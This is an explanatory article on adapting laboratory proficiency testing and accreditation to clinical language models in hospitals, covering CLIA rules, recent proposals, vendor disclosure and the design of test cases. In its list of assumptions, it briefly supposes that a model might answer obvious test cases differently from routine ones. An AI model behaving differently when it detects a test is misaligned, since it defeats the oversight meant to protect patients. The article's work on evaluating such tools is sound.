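# Proficiency testing for clinical language models in use, on the model of laboratory accreditation

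## How laboratories are proficiency tested, and who proposes the same for medical AI

In proficiency testing (PT), an outside body checks the work of laboratories. It sends samples of the same material to many laboratories without telling them what the samples contain, then scores each laboratory's answers against a target value. In the United States, a laboratory that keeps failing can lose permission to run the test. Much of the world calls proficiency testing external quality assessment (EQA). Since December 2024, several authors and professional bodies, mostly from laboratory medicine, have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence in patient care.

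Much of the AI now arriving in hospitals works with language. A large language model is software that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to text. A clinical language model is a product that a company or hospital builds from one for use in patient care. It may listen to a consultation and draft the note, answer a doctor's questions about a patient's chart, or advise on triage, which means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. Hospitals normally buy these products from vendors, who often build them on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. The product's answers depend on its configuration at each site, which includes the underlying model, the instructions the vendor or hospital gives it, the documents it retrieves, its settings and the records it can reach.

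Suppose a hospital carefully tests such a product on several hundred of its own charts before buying it. A year later, the vendor may have moved to a newer foundation model, the IT department may have reworded the instructions, and a revised guideline may have made a right answer wrong. The earlier result then describes a configuration the hospital no longer runs. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, lists software updates, changes in the data, and shifts in patients or workflow as reasons why performance can change after installation, which is usually called drift. *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* (Raymond, 2026) compares drift to a laboratory analyser losing calibration, except that drift in an AI tool rarely sets off an alarm.

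Few hospitals seem to have a routine for catching problems with the AI systems they use. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a qualitative study, found that monitoring and maintenance of these systems were not well developed, though participants had plenty of ideas about how to do it. One clinical informaticist wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a check of the data and the model's performance every three months.

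*Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, Marrington and colleagues, 2025) traces the proficiency testing of laboratories to surveys in the United States in the late 1940s and in Britain in the early 1950s. Laboratories that received the same material reported results that differed two- to fourfold, even when the sample was only the pure substance in water, and differences in method did not explain the variation. The surveys pushed laboratories to adopt internal quality control, in which each laboratory checks its own work. Those checks could not make results comparable between laboratories, and national external quality assessment (EQA) programmes followed in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

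### One laboratory, one cycle

In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) govern the proficiency testing of laboratories. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, administers the law, and the detailed rules are in Part 493 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A hospital laboratory's blood potassium test is a good example, because the result is a simple number and doctors act on it quickly.

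Under CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, a laboratory must first enrol in proficiency testing if it performs nonwaived tests on any of a list of regulated analytes. An analyte is the substance a test measures, and waived tests are simple ones, such as many pregnancy tests, that the law exempts from most of its requirements. Under the eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the official online text of Part 493, the laboratory chooses a CMS-approved programme, notifies the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) of its choice and stays in that programme for at least a year. It also authorises the programme to release the laboratory's results to HHS, partly so that the public can see them.

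Potassium is on the federal list of analytes that require proficiency testing. For a test not on the list, the laboratory has to establish and maintain accuracy by its own means. The list changes slowly. The original rules date from 1992, and CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) updated the analytes in a final rule whose testing provisions took effect only in July 2024. A federal list of AI tasks updated that slowly would probably be out of date by the time it took effect.

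For most kinds of test, the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires programmes to send laboratories at least five samples per event, in at least three events a year at roughly equal intervals. Mycobacteriology, which covers the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and their relatives, needs only two events. For potassium, the samples are serum, plasma or blood, and over the year they must cover the range of values a laboratory would expect in patients. In bacteriology, at least a quarter of the samples must contain the organism that matters mixed with the harmless ones that normally live alongside it, the content must vary over time, and the programme must describe its planned samples to HHS six months before the year begins.

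The laboratory must then treat these samples as it treats patients' samples. The staff who normally measure potassium test these samples too, alongside the day's ordinary work, using the usual method and the usual number of measurements. A laboratory that measures each patient's sample once may not measure a PT sample three times and report the average. Until the deadline for results has passed, staff may not discuss the results with another laboratory or another site of the same organisation. The laboratory also may not send a PT sample elsewhere for an analysis that it is certified to do itself. This offence is called PT referral, and if CMS finds that it was intentional, it may revoke the laboratory's certificate for at least a year. If the laboratory would normally send a patient's sample to a second laboratory for confirmation, it must stop work on the PT sample at that point.

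The person who ran the samples and the laboratory director both sign a statement that the samples were handled in the routine way, and the laboratory keeps the records for two years. PT is required only for the primary method, so a back-up analyser need not take part. The test is not blind, because the staff know which five tubes came from the PT programme, although they do not know the potassium concentration. The rules rely on signatures and penalties to keep them from taking extra care with those tubes.

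To score results, a programme first sets a target value. For a quantity such as potassium, it may use the mean of all participants' results, after removing those more than three standard deviations from the mean, or the value from a reference method. If no reference method exists, it can use the mean of a peer group of laboratories with similar instruments and reagents. A programme may decline to grade a sample only after checking for 80 percent agreement both among ten or more expert "referee" laboratories and among all participants.

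A potassium result is acceptable if it is within 0.3 millimoles per litre of the target. Suppose the targets are 2.9, 3.6, 4.2, 5.0 and 6.1, and the laboratory reports 3.0, 3.7, 4.6, 5.1 and 6.2. Every result is high, but only the 4.6 is outside the limit. The laboratory scores 80 percent, the minimum needed to pass under the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*. The same minimum applies to each analyte in chemistry, to the laboratory's overall score for the event, and to most other kinds of test. Blood grouping and compatibility testing, where one mistake can kill a patient, require 100 percent. A laboratory that does not take part, or returns its results late, scores zero unless it had stopped testing patients at the time and meets some further conditions.

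Cervical smears are an exception, because American law tests the people who read the slides rather than the laboratory. Every reader must pass a test at least once a year, scoring at least 90 percent on ten slides in no more than two hours. Anyone who fails three times must stop reading slides until after 35 hours of further education and another test. Of the work covered by proficiency testing, reading these slides depends most on an individual's eye.

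A single failed event counts as "unsatisfactory" performance, and the laboratory must train its staff, get any technical help it needs, and document what it did. Failing two events in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful" performance. CMS steps in only at that point, often ordering training the first time and, in worse cases, imposing sanctions on the laboratory's certificate or Medicare payments.

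### The checks around it

A fault that begins the day after one round of proficiency testing closes can continue for most of four months before the next test samples arrive. Laboratories can tolerate this because they also use other checks that run much more often.

A laboratory needs a certificate to report patient results. It can get one through inspection by CMS or its agents, or through accreditation by a private non-profit organisation that CMS has approved. The College of American Pathologists (2026) reports that it accredits over 8,300 laboratories. CMS checks the accreditors by re-inspecting some of their laboratories and calculating the share in which it found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed.

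Before a laboratory reports patient results from a new test, it has to show that the test works there. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved the test and the laboratory hasn't modified it, the laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and range, and that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. If the laboratory has modified or invented the test, it must establish these figures itself, along with others such as sensitivity and interference from other substances. Similarly, a hospital that rewrites the vendor's instructions to an AI model, or connects the model to its own documents, looks more like a laboratory that modified its test than one that uses a test unchanged.

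After that, the laboratory verifies calibration at least once every six months, and after events such as a complete change of reagents, using materials of known value at the bottom, middle and top of the range. Each day it tests patients, it also runs controls, which for potassium are two materials of different concentrations. It may not report patient results until the controls are within limits.

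Buchta and colleagues clearly describe the division of labour between internal quality control and EQA, which goes back to a World Health Organization consensus conference in Europe. Laboratories use internal quality control to decide whether today's results are good enough to release. EQA compares past results across laboratories to show whether they agree. An analyser that consistently reads high may pass its daily controls for months if the laboratory set their limits on that same analyser, and only a comparison with an outside target is likely to expose the error. However, a PT score arrives too late to stop any particular wrong result from reaching a patient.

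Outside the United States, proficiency testing is often enforced less strictly. The international federation for clinical chemistry reserves "proficiency testing" for evaluation with a regulatory purpose and "external quality assessment" for evaluation with an educational one, though Buchta and colleagues report that most people use the terms interchangeably. In their table of national rules, 21 countries legally require laboratories to take part. They record direct financial consequences for poor results in only six: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Slovakia and the United States. Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands have no legal requirement, but laboratories there may still have to take part because ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, demands it, and a payer may insist on accreditation to that standard. Anyone starting a scheme for AI would therefore have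 a precedent for doing so without a statute.

### The proposals

In *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024) proposed a framework, modeled on laboratory regulation, for AI-based clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians about particular patients. They judged existing regulation insufficient to ensure safety, effectiveness and equity at the bedside. They also saw the history of laboratory regulation partly as a warning that the balance between safety and innovation can be fragile.

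Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute to which Herman and Weissman belong, explains their reasoning. They argue that the FDA evaluates products that do not usually change and does not oversee bedside care. An AI system's performance depends on local patients and even on how a hospital defines its data, and both can shift, so oversight has to happen where care is delivered. Herman, who directs a hospital endocrinology laboratory, values CLIA mainly because it makes one person, the laboratory director, accountable and requires constant verification and written policies. CLIA also matches its scrutiny to risk, with light scrutiny for a pregnancy test and heavy scrutiny for a cancer screening test. Herman would have companies that host clinical AI products carry part of the responsibility, as commercial laboratories do. Herman and Weissman concede that nobody has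 settled who would pay, and they expect electronic records vendors to call the system too burdensome.

Penn LDI notes that about a week earlier, another team, led by researchers at Duke and the state universities of Utah and Texas, had published a similar proposal to extend CLIA to AI. The team looked for overlap between the quality requirements for laboratories and those that clinical AI would need, and suggested changes to the CLIA model. It saw the modified model as a complement to central regulation that would keep institutions and professionals accountable for a system throughout its life.

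Both papers propose something like the whole of CLIA, with PT as one component. So does Raymond, a pathologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in an opinion piece published on 9 April 2026. She argues that hospitals have wrongly treated AI as an information technology project. A records system stores and retrieves information, she writes, while a clinical AI tool, like a laboratory instrument, takes an input and returns a claim about a patient. She wants validation before use, continuing quality control, defined accountability and regulation "with teeth". She mentions PT once, in a list of things that laboratories already do. She argues that people who know the laboratory framework should be included when others design the governance of clinical AI, not that pathologists should govern all of it.

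The College of American Pathologists came closer to proposing PT itself in a letter to HHS of 23 February 2026, which answered the department's request for advice on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care. The College offered its accreditation and PT programmes as a model for evaluating, monitoring and safely deploying AI tools. It noted that its accredited laboratories must take part in external PT, or make an alternative assessment, at least twice a year, and held that AI systems need monitoring at least as often as conventional tests. It also conceded that CLIA does not directly apply to other medical specialties, and that models differ so much in design that a single standard way of establishing their trustworthiness is hard to define.

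The plainest and most recent request for PT is in *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (Clarke, Bunch, Pagaduan and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief written in July 2026 for the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional society. The fifth of its eleven recommendations is that professional societies, regulators and accrediting organisations together develop independent evaluation programmes "analogous to laboratory proficiency testing". The programmes would assess performance objectively, let organisations compare themselves with one another and pick up emerging risks. The recommendation is two sentences long and does not specify what a test case would look like, how many a hospital would receive, what score would count as a pass, or what would follow a failure. Clarke and colleagues also ask for oversight in proportion to risk, so that a tool that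 influences diagnosis or triage would face more scrutiny than one that books appointments.

Starting with PT alone seems more practical than applying the whole laboratory system to medical AI, though the consequences would be weaker. Extending CLIA beyond laboratories would presumably take legislation or at least a long rulemaking, while a professional society could start a voluntary round of test cases with whatever hospitals agreed to join, much as EQA began in many countries. In a laboratory, a PT score matters because a director has to answer for it, daily controls cover the months between tests, and the laboratory's certificate is at stake. A hospital with none of these would probably receive its score and do nothing about it.

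The proponents also have an interest in seeing these proposals adopted. The College describes itself as a leading provider of both accreditation and PT, and in its letter it asks for new federal money and offers to take part in the work. The ADLM brief argues that laboratories should play a central role in governing healthcare AI, and that payment should cover governance as well as the AI's outputs. Herman and Raymond are both pathologists. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, since people who have run such a system for decades are the most likely to see where else it might fit. But it is a reason to treat phrases such as the College's "existing, proven system" with some care. Laboratories have decades of experience with CLIA for laboratory tests, while the proposals for clinical language models have not been tried.

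### What the comparison takes for granted

Laboratory proficiency testing rests on assumptions that can go unstated for a potassium test because they hold well enough, but each needs an argument or, preferably, evidence for a language model.

1. The thing that takes the test is the thing that serves patients. A potassium result comes from an instrument that the laboratory controls. A language model's answer comes from a configuration that belongs partly to other companies, and Clarke and colleagues note that hospitals may know little about the changes vendors make to systems already in use.

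2. A test sample behaves in the test as a real patient's sample would. Laboratory scientists call this property commutability. An invented patient record may be tidier than a real one, or odd in ways that a model picks up and a doctor does not.

3. Somebody can say what the right answer is. A vial of serum has a potassium concentration whether or not the participants agree about it. Two careful physicians will write two different discharge summaries for the same patient, and both may be good. The analogy is probably under most strain here. Raymond adds that a wrong laboratory result is at least a number, which a doctor can question or repeat, while an AI system can return a wrong answer that is fluent, confident and more persuasive for being so. She finds no clean laboratory analogy for that.

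4. The test does not change the behaviour of whatever takes it. Laboratories rely on a signed statement and the fear of losing a certificate. A vendor can sign a statement too, but the signature would not stop a model from answering an obvious test case differently from a routine one.

5. A handful of samples can stand for the rest. Potassium varies along one scale, and five samples can cover low, normal and high. The questions doctors ask about charts do not line up on any scale.

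6. Rounds come often enough to catch a change. Three a year suffice in laboratories partly because daily controls watch the time between, and Raymond reports that most health systems have nothing resembling such a programme for their AI tools.

7. Somebody has the power to act on a failure. CMS can take away a laboratory's certificate. A hospital's language model generally has none to lose.

8. A pass says something about patients. A potassium result usually reaches the doctor as the laboratory reported it, whereas the doctor who receives a drafted note may correct it, sign it unread or throw it away.

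## Deciding what is tested when vendors disclose little

When a laboratory fails its potassium test, the cause may be an expired reagent, a badly calibrated analyser, a technician who mixed up two tubes or a clerk who typed 4.6 for 4.2. The score does not show which, and it doesn't have to, because the laboratory holds the certificate and is responsible for all of them. Nobody is responsible for a clinical language model in the same way. One company trains the foundation model, another builds the product around it, a hospital connects the product to its records, and a doctor decides whether to believe the answer. The designers of a PT scheme have to choose which of these to test, usually without knowing much about what the companies have built.

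### One product at forty hospitals

In an invented example, one vendor sells 40 hospitals a tool that answers clinicians' medication questions from the patient's chart. The tool runs on another company's foundation model. When a clinician types a question, the vendor's software collects the relevant parts of the chart and passages from the hospital's drug policies. It adds the vendor's instructions, such as to state a dose and the reason for it, and sends everything to the foundation model, which writes the answer.

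Suppose doctors at two of these hospitals ask what dose of enoxaparin, an injected drug that prevents blood clots, to give an 82-year-old woman who weighs 50 kilograms. The usual preventive dose is 40 milligrams a day. On the American label, it is 30 milligrams if the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys work, is below 30 millilitres per minute. Doctors commonly estimate a woman's clearance as 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × blood creatinine).

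Hospital A has connected the tool to its laboratory results, which include this morning's creatinine of 1.6 milligrams per decilitre. The tool estimates kidney function at 21 and recommends 30 milligrams. Hospital B has not connected its laboratory results, so the latest value the tool can find is 0.9, in a clinic letter from three months ago. With that value, the tool estimates kidney function at 38 and recommends 40 milligrams, which raises this patient's risk of bleeding. Both hospitals run the same model with the same vendor instructions, and the arithmetic is correct both times.

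Hospitals can also get different answers when nobody has made a mistake. A third hospital's policy might call for ordinary heparin when kidney function is this poor, and a tool that retrieves that policy should recommend heparin.

### Four things a scheme could test

Testing the foundation model alone would be cheapest. The scheme operator could send test cases to the model without involving a hospital, and one result would be relevant to every product built on it. The foundation-model company would be the natural participant. The test could catch an update that made the model worse at arithmetic or at recalling drug interactions. But it would miss the error at Hospital B, because the operator would have typed the correct creatinine into the test case. It would also miss a fault in the vendor's instructions.

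The operator could instead test the vendor's product. The vendor would enrol and probably pass the cost on to its customers. This would catch a careless change to the instructions that affected all 40 hospitals. However, the vendor would set up the copy under test, presumably with every data connection working, so the test would be closer to a manufacturer's evaluation of its own analyser than to PT.

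A vendor's results may not carry over to hospitals. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, describe a sepsis alert that the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. An independent evaluation in 2021 found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and that only 12 percent of its alerts were right. The evaluation differed from the vendor's in method and setting, and the alert was not a language model, but the gap between the two sets of results is large enough to make an outside check at the hospital worthwhile.

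Testing the configuration at each hospital comes closest to what laboratories do. The hospital enrols, and the test cases go through its own copy of the tool, with its own connections and policies. Hospital B's missing laboratory results would show up as wrong doses, a problem that testing only the product would miss. If all 40 hospitals receive comparable cases, comparing their errors also tests the product and helps to locate a fault. When one hospital does badly, its own set-up is the likely cause, and when all of them get worse together, the cause is probably the vendor or the foundation-model company.

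Testing the tool alone would still miss how clinicians use its answers. One doctor might remember this morning's creatinine and ignore a wrong dose, while another might misread a correct answer. To catch these cases, the operator would have to test clinicians while they use the tool, much as US law requires testing for people who read cervical smears. Hospitals or professional boards would enrol the clinicians. But good doctors can hide a tool's faults. If a hospital's doctors correct every wrong dose during the test, the hospital passes, and a tired resident could later miss the same error.

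The cost depends mainly on how many answers someone has to read. The table is based on 50 test cases per round, ten minutes of expert time per answer, and 20 clinicians at each hospital answering ten cases each. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real scheme.

| What the scheme tests | Who enrols | Participants | Answers to score | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Foundation-model company | 1 | 50 | 8 hours |
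| Vendor's product | Vendor | 1 | 50 | 8 hours |
| Configuration | Hospital | 40 | 2,000 | 333 hours |
| Clinician using the tool | Hospital or professional board | 800 | 8,000 | 1,333 hours |

Writing the cases adds about the same cost to every row. Clinicians would also need time to take the test, and hospitals would have to load the cases into their systems. Software could do some of the scoring, which would narrow the gaps between rows.

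The configuration seems the best choice for a first scheme, because it is the smallest unit that includes everything that shapes the answer, and the hospital is the one party with a duty of care to the patient. Zhang and colleagues take a similar position on regulation. They expect regulators to struggle to review each of the growing number of algorithms inside electronic records. As a possible solution, they suggest judging whether a hospital and its suppliers together can deploy AI safely, based on the hospital's digital infrastructure, relationship with suppliers, quality systems, staff training and openness to external audit. They also note the main drawback, that small hospitals serving poorer patients may lack the staff and data systems to qualify. A PT scheme would have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a hospital needs less expertise to receive test cases than to write its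 own.

Enrolling the hospital makes it responsible for parts it neither built nor controls. Laboratories accept this with analysers, but a laboratory knows which analyser it bought and can usually tell when the analyser changes. In its February letter, the College of American Pathologists objected to physicians being solely liable for a model's faults and wanted developers to share the liability, because they know how they designed the tool. A PT scheme could at least send each vendor its customers' results, so that a fault affecting 40 hospitals is reported to someone who can fix it.

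### What hospitals learn from vendors

To enrol its configuration, Hospital B has to be able to describe it. The best public account of what hospitals know comes from the California Department of Justice (2026). The state's attorney general began asking hospitals about their commercial decision tools in August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, and said important information was hidden behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that reduced bias.

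The inquiry covered decision tools in general and began before most language-model products existed. The letter also gives no counts, and the attorney general wrote it to oppose a federal proposal. But his findings fit what the laboratory profession reports. The College listed poor understanding of how developers train their models among the biggest barriers to adoption. It also wanted to know something as basic as whether a tool is static, with fixed parameters, or adaptive, meaning it keeps changing after installation.

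For a language model, even an honest answer of "static" may mislead, because the vendor can still replace the foundation model or reword the instructions. Most of the public evidence concerns training data, bias and validation. At every round, a scheme operator would also need the foundation model's version, the current instructions and the date either was last changed, but much less of the evidence covers these. Sometimes the vendor may not know that the foundation model has changed. If the company that makes it alters it without changing its name, the vendor finds out only if that company announces the change or the answers start to look different.

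Contracts could fill these gaps, but they could also make things worse. Vendors and hospitals usually keep their agreements confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many forbid hospitals to test a product independently or publish the results. Some database companies have long used licences that forbid customers to publish benchmark results, which is a discouraging precedent. American hospitals have some protection when they buy federally certified records software. Under a 2020 rule, its developers may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience of using it. The medication tool in the example is an add-on from a separate company, which may hold no certification, in which case the rule would not apply.

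### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

The United States briefly required some disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. Most hospitals buy certified software because they need it for Medicare's interoperability programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) added new certification conditions for "decision support interventions". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes them as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

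According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule covered any technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to support a decision, whatever its purpose and however low its risk. A language model that recommends doses would seem to fit. But the duties fell only on developers of certified software, for tools they supplied as part of their own products, so they might not apply to a separate company's medication tool.

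From January 2025, these developers had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, a disclosure often compared to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a commentary site about medicine and AI, lists what the attributes covered: who built the tool and who funded it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

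ONC has now repealed both requirements. It proposed the repeal in December 2025, in a rule known as HTI-5, and released the final version on 26 October 2026. The main provisions of the rule (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026) take effect 60 days after publication, a date Nonalgorithmic gives as 28 December. ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had planned, but the AI disclosures were among the requirements it dropped. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor drift.

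ONC set out its reasons in the Federal Register (2025). Apart from new executive orders on AI, it had four:

- Most clinicians lack the time or training to use the attributes. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that the rule had led anybody to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data.
- ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction alone, and saw no sign of them.
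- The rule burdened makers of certified software while other companies selling similar AI had no such duties, and ONC lacked the authority to cover everyone.
- Developers told ONC that the requirements were holding back innovation.

The opponents' best reply is that ONC looked for the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the repeal, and that some said the real audience was a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A committee might read the attributes once, before a purchase, even if no nurse opened them at the bedside. The California Department of Justice added that providers had told its investigators they very much wanted understandable information from vendors. It also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In 2025 the coalition collected more than 150 responses from members,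 about 90 percent of which rated transparency as important. The coalition also tried its own version of the label in 36 health systems.

Neither side has much evidence about benefits. The rule had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, which left little time for anyone to publish a study. ONC's claim that clinicians lacked time for the attributes rested on a letter from the records vendors' trade association. The opponents showed demand for the information but did not identify a hospital that had rejected or repaired a tool because of it, and people can tell a survey that transparency matters without using the information themselves. ONC's complaint about uneven coverage is fair, but it also supports extending the rule to the other companies. California's attorney general replied that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, so the standards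 for that software influence the rest of the market.

ONC says in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in patient care decision tools. The FDA does not review many of the decision tools inside health records, so of the two, only the discrimination rule covers them. The College wants to keep the source attributes but repeal the discrimination rule, arguing that it holds physicians responsible for bias that vendors are better equipped to detect. California's attorney general thinks hospitals will find that rule harder to obey without the attributes.

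The repeal matters less to a PT scheme than the argument about it might suggest, because the attributes were the vendor's description of its product. Hospitals A and B would have received the same 31 entries, none of which would have mentioned B's missing laboratory results. The entries on validation would still have been useful as a record of what the vendor promised, which a hospital could have compared with its PT scores. From 28 December, no federal certification rule will require the developer to keep monitoring a predictive tool after installation, so an outside check will be more valuable, but its operator will have less information to start from.

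### How far a test of answers can go

Proficiency testing looks well suited to products that outsiders cannot inspect, because the operator can send an input and score the output without access to the model's parameters, training data or instructions. Laboratories have worked this way for decades with analysers whose manufacturers treat the reagents as trade secrets.

There is some evidence that AI can also be tested without examining the software. An evaluation of Epic's sepsis alert compared its outputs with what happened to patients. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI helps decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the decisions. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the AI's refusals to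 approve. This does not prove that the clinicians were right each time, but a disagreement of that size needs an explanation, especially as the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials.

Testing a model's answers cannot show why they got worse. Suppose Hospital B's model answers 46 of 50 cases correctly in March and 39 of 50 in July. The vendor may have changed its instructions to the model, the foundation-model company may have updated the model, or somebody at the hospital may have uploaded an outdated policy. The July cases may also have been harder. If the other 39 hospitals did as well as before, the operator can attribute the drop to Hospital B. If they all did worse, the operator can attribute it to the companies, but cannot tell which one unless another vendor's product on the same foundation model also got worse. Learning more requires examining the system itself, which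 only the companies can do.

A good score can go out of date, just as a hospital's own tests before purchase can. If the vendor of the medication tool switches to a new foundation model in August without telling its customers, 40 hospitals will keep citing a July pass for software they no longer run.

PT only partly gets around secrecy. An operator can judge a product without knowing how it works, but it has to know which product it judged. Identifying the product takes far less disclosure than HTI-1 demanded. A vendor can keep its instructions secret and still publish a hash of them, a short code computed from the text that changes if any word is altered. The hospital would learn that the instructions had changed without learning what they were. The vendor could give fuller details to a regulator in confidence, as in the FDA's idea of master files for foundation models.

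### The minimum to demand

A scheme could run without knowing anything about a model's training data, useful as that would be after a failure. It could not run properly without these four things:

1. A version identifier attached to every answer. It should cover the foundation model's exact release, the vendor's software and instructions, and the hospital's documents and data connections. One identifier per round is not enough, because a vendor may update the product halfway through, or send easy questions to a cheaper model and hard ones to a better one.

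2. Notice of changes, with dates. The vendor should warn hospitals and the scheme operator before it changes the model, the instructions or the way the product searches the chart, and should tell them promptly afterwards when it has to make an urgent repair. It will need a similar promise from the foundation-model company. Hospitals have to report their own changes too, since Hospital B's IT department can alter the answers as easily as the vendor can. Vendors who complained about the burden of HTI-1 will probably complain about this, and the operator may have to exempt trivial changes.

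3. Access to the live product. Test cases should go through the same screens, connections and settings that clinicians use, and not through a demonstration copy. The contract has to permit this explicitly, because a vendor could otherwise treat repeated test questions as misuse.

4. Permission to publish. American laboratories already let their PT programme release their results. An AI scheme should be able to publish scores under the product's name, or at the very least show them to every participating hospital. Results tend to stay private otherwise. In WISeR's first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors and did not announce it. The public found out from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

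Because the federal requirement is ending, hospitals will have to get these terms by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to ask for them again at every model update. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to do this alone. Forty customers that present the same clause at renewal have a better chance, and the scheme operator could draft it for them. If the vendor still refuses, the operator can print "version not disclosed" beside the product's score, where other buyers will see it.

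## Writing test cases and reference answers

To make a potassium sample, a PT programme takes serum, adjusts its potassium concentration and fills the vials. A test case for the medication tool needs a patient with a chart, a clinician's question about her, and an agreed account of what a good answer contains. The scheme operator has to define what the tool is for, list the errors that could hurt somebody, choose which situations to test, write the cases, settle the right answers, try the cases out and retire them after use. Researchers who build clinical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, have done most of these steps separately, and operators can learn from both their methods and their mistakes.

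### What the tool is for and how it could cause harm

The definition of intended use should be narrow enough to exclude some uses. For the medication tool at the 40 hospitals, it might be to answer clinicians' questions about doses, interactions and monitoring for adult patients, using the chart and the hospital's drug policies. That excludes questions about children and about diagnosis. The vendor's description is a reasonable draft, but the hospitals' logs record what clinicians actually type. If one question in ten concerns a child, the operator must either write cases about children or tell hospitals that the score does not cover children.

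*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) is a good public starting point for the list of harmful errors. In the study, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed the medicines of National Health Service patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician checked its work on 277 of them. There were 178 failures in 148 patients, and only 25 were factual mistakes, such as wrong ingredients for a brand of heart drug. In the rest, the model had the pharmacology right but misjudged the patient or the health service. It told a woman taking two strengths of ramipril to stop one of them, although together they made up a dose that no single tablet provides. It told another woman to stop her contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative. Test cases covering only drug facts would have missed about six in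 seven of these failures.

Normand and colleagues also used World Health Organization categories to grade the harm each failure would cause if somebody followed the advice unchecked. About 48 percent of the failures would have caused no harm, 44 percent mild harm and 7.5 percent moderate harm. One failure, advice to stop a heart-rate drug immediately, was potentially severe. An operator could grade its own list on the same scale and classify errors that could kill or badly injure a patient as critical. The British list needs additions, though, because one clinician made all the judgments and the records contained codes but no free-text notes. Incident reports from the participating hospitals would be the obvious source.

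### Choosing cases by frequency and severity

If the operator samples questions in proportion to how often clinicians ask them, a round may contain no dangerous ones. If it picks only dangerous ones, the score is a poor measure of performance on ordinary work. Normand and colleagues combined the two approaches. Of 200,000 patients, 8,326, or about 4 percent, met at least one of ten indicators of risky prescribing. They drew 100 of these, 100 without an indicator but with similar age, sex and number of prescriptions, and 100 more without an indicator, half of whom the model had flagged. Patients without problems are worth including because a tool that flags every patient will catch every dangerous prescription. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a real problem, but also 12 of the 71 who had none.

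Suppose a round has 30 common questions and 20 dangerous ones, and a hospital's tool gets 28 and 14 right. Its raw score is 42 out of 50, or 84 percent. If dangerous situations make up 4 percent of real questions, its estimated accuracy in everyday use is 0.96 × 93.3 + 0.04 × 70, or about 92 percent. Neither figure shows that the tool fails three in ten of the dangerous questions, where errors are most likely to hurt somebody, so the operator should report the two groups separately.

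Testing a tool on common situations can overstate its ability for another reason. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that models did better in common fields such as emergency medicine and gastroenterology than in dentistry, paediatric surgery or allergy, probably because their training data included more text about the common conditions.

### When a test sample does not behave like a patient's

Laboratories have long known that a sample can contain exactly the right amount of a substance and still give a misleading test, because it does not behave as a patient's sample would. Such a sample lacks commutability. A round may need the same abnormal sample for several hundred laboratories, so organisers pool, spike, stabilise or freeze-dry patients' blood. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* explains that this processing can alter the substance itself or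 add something that interferes with one manufacturer's method and not another's. Laboratory scientists call this distortion a matrix effect, where the matrix is everything in the sample except the substance they are measuring.

*Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared five bedside glucose meters with a laboratory analyser, using patients' samples. For each meter, the researchers drew a line relating the two sets of results, with a band around it that should hold 95 percent of patients' results. A test material is commutable on a meter if its result falls inside the band. Three commercial control materials fell inside it on three, two and four of the five meters, while fresh whole blood that the researchers prepared did so on all five. A hospital whose meter reads patients' samples correctly could therefore fail a round because of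 the commercial test material.

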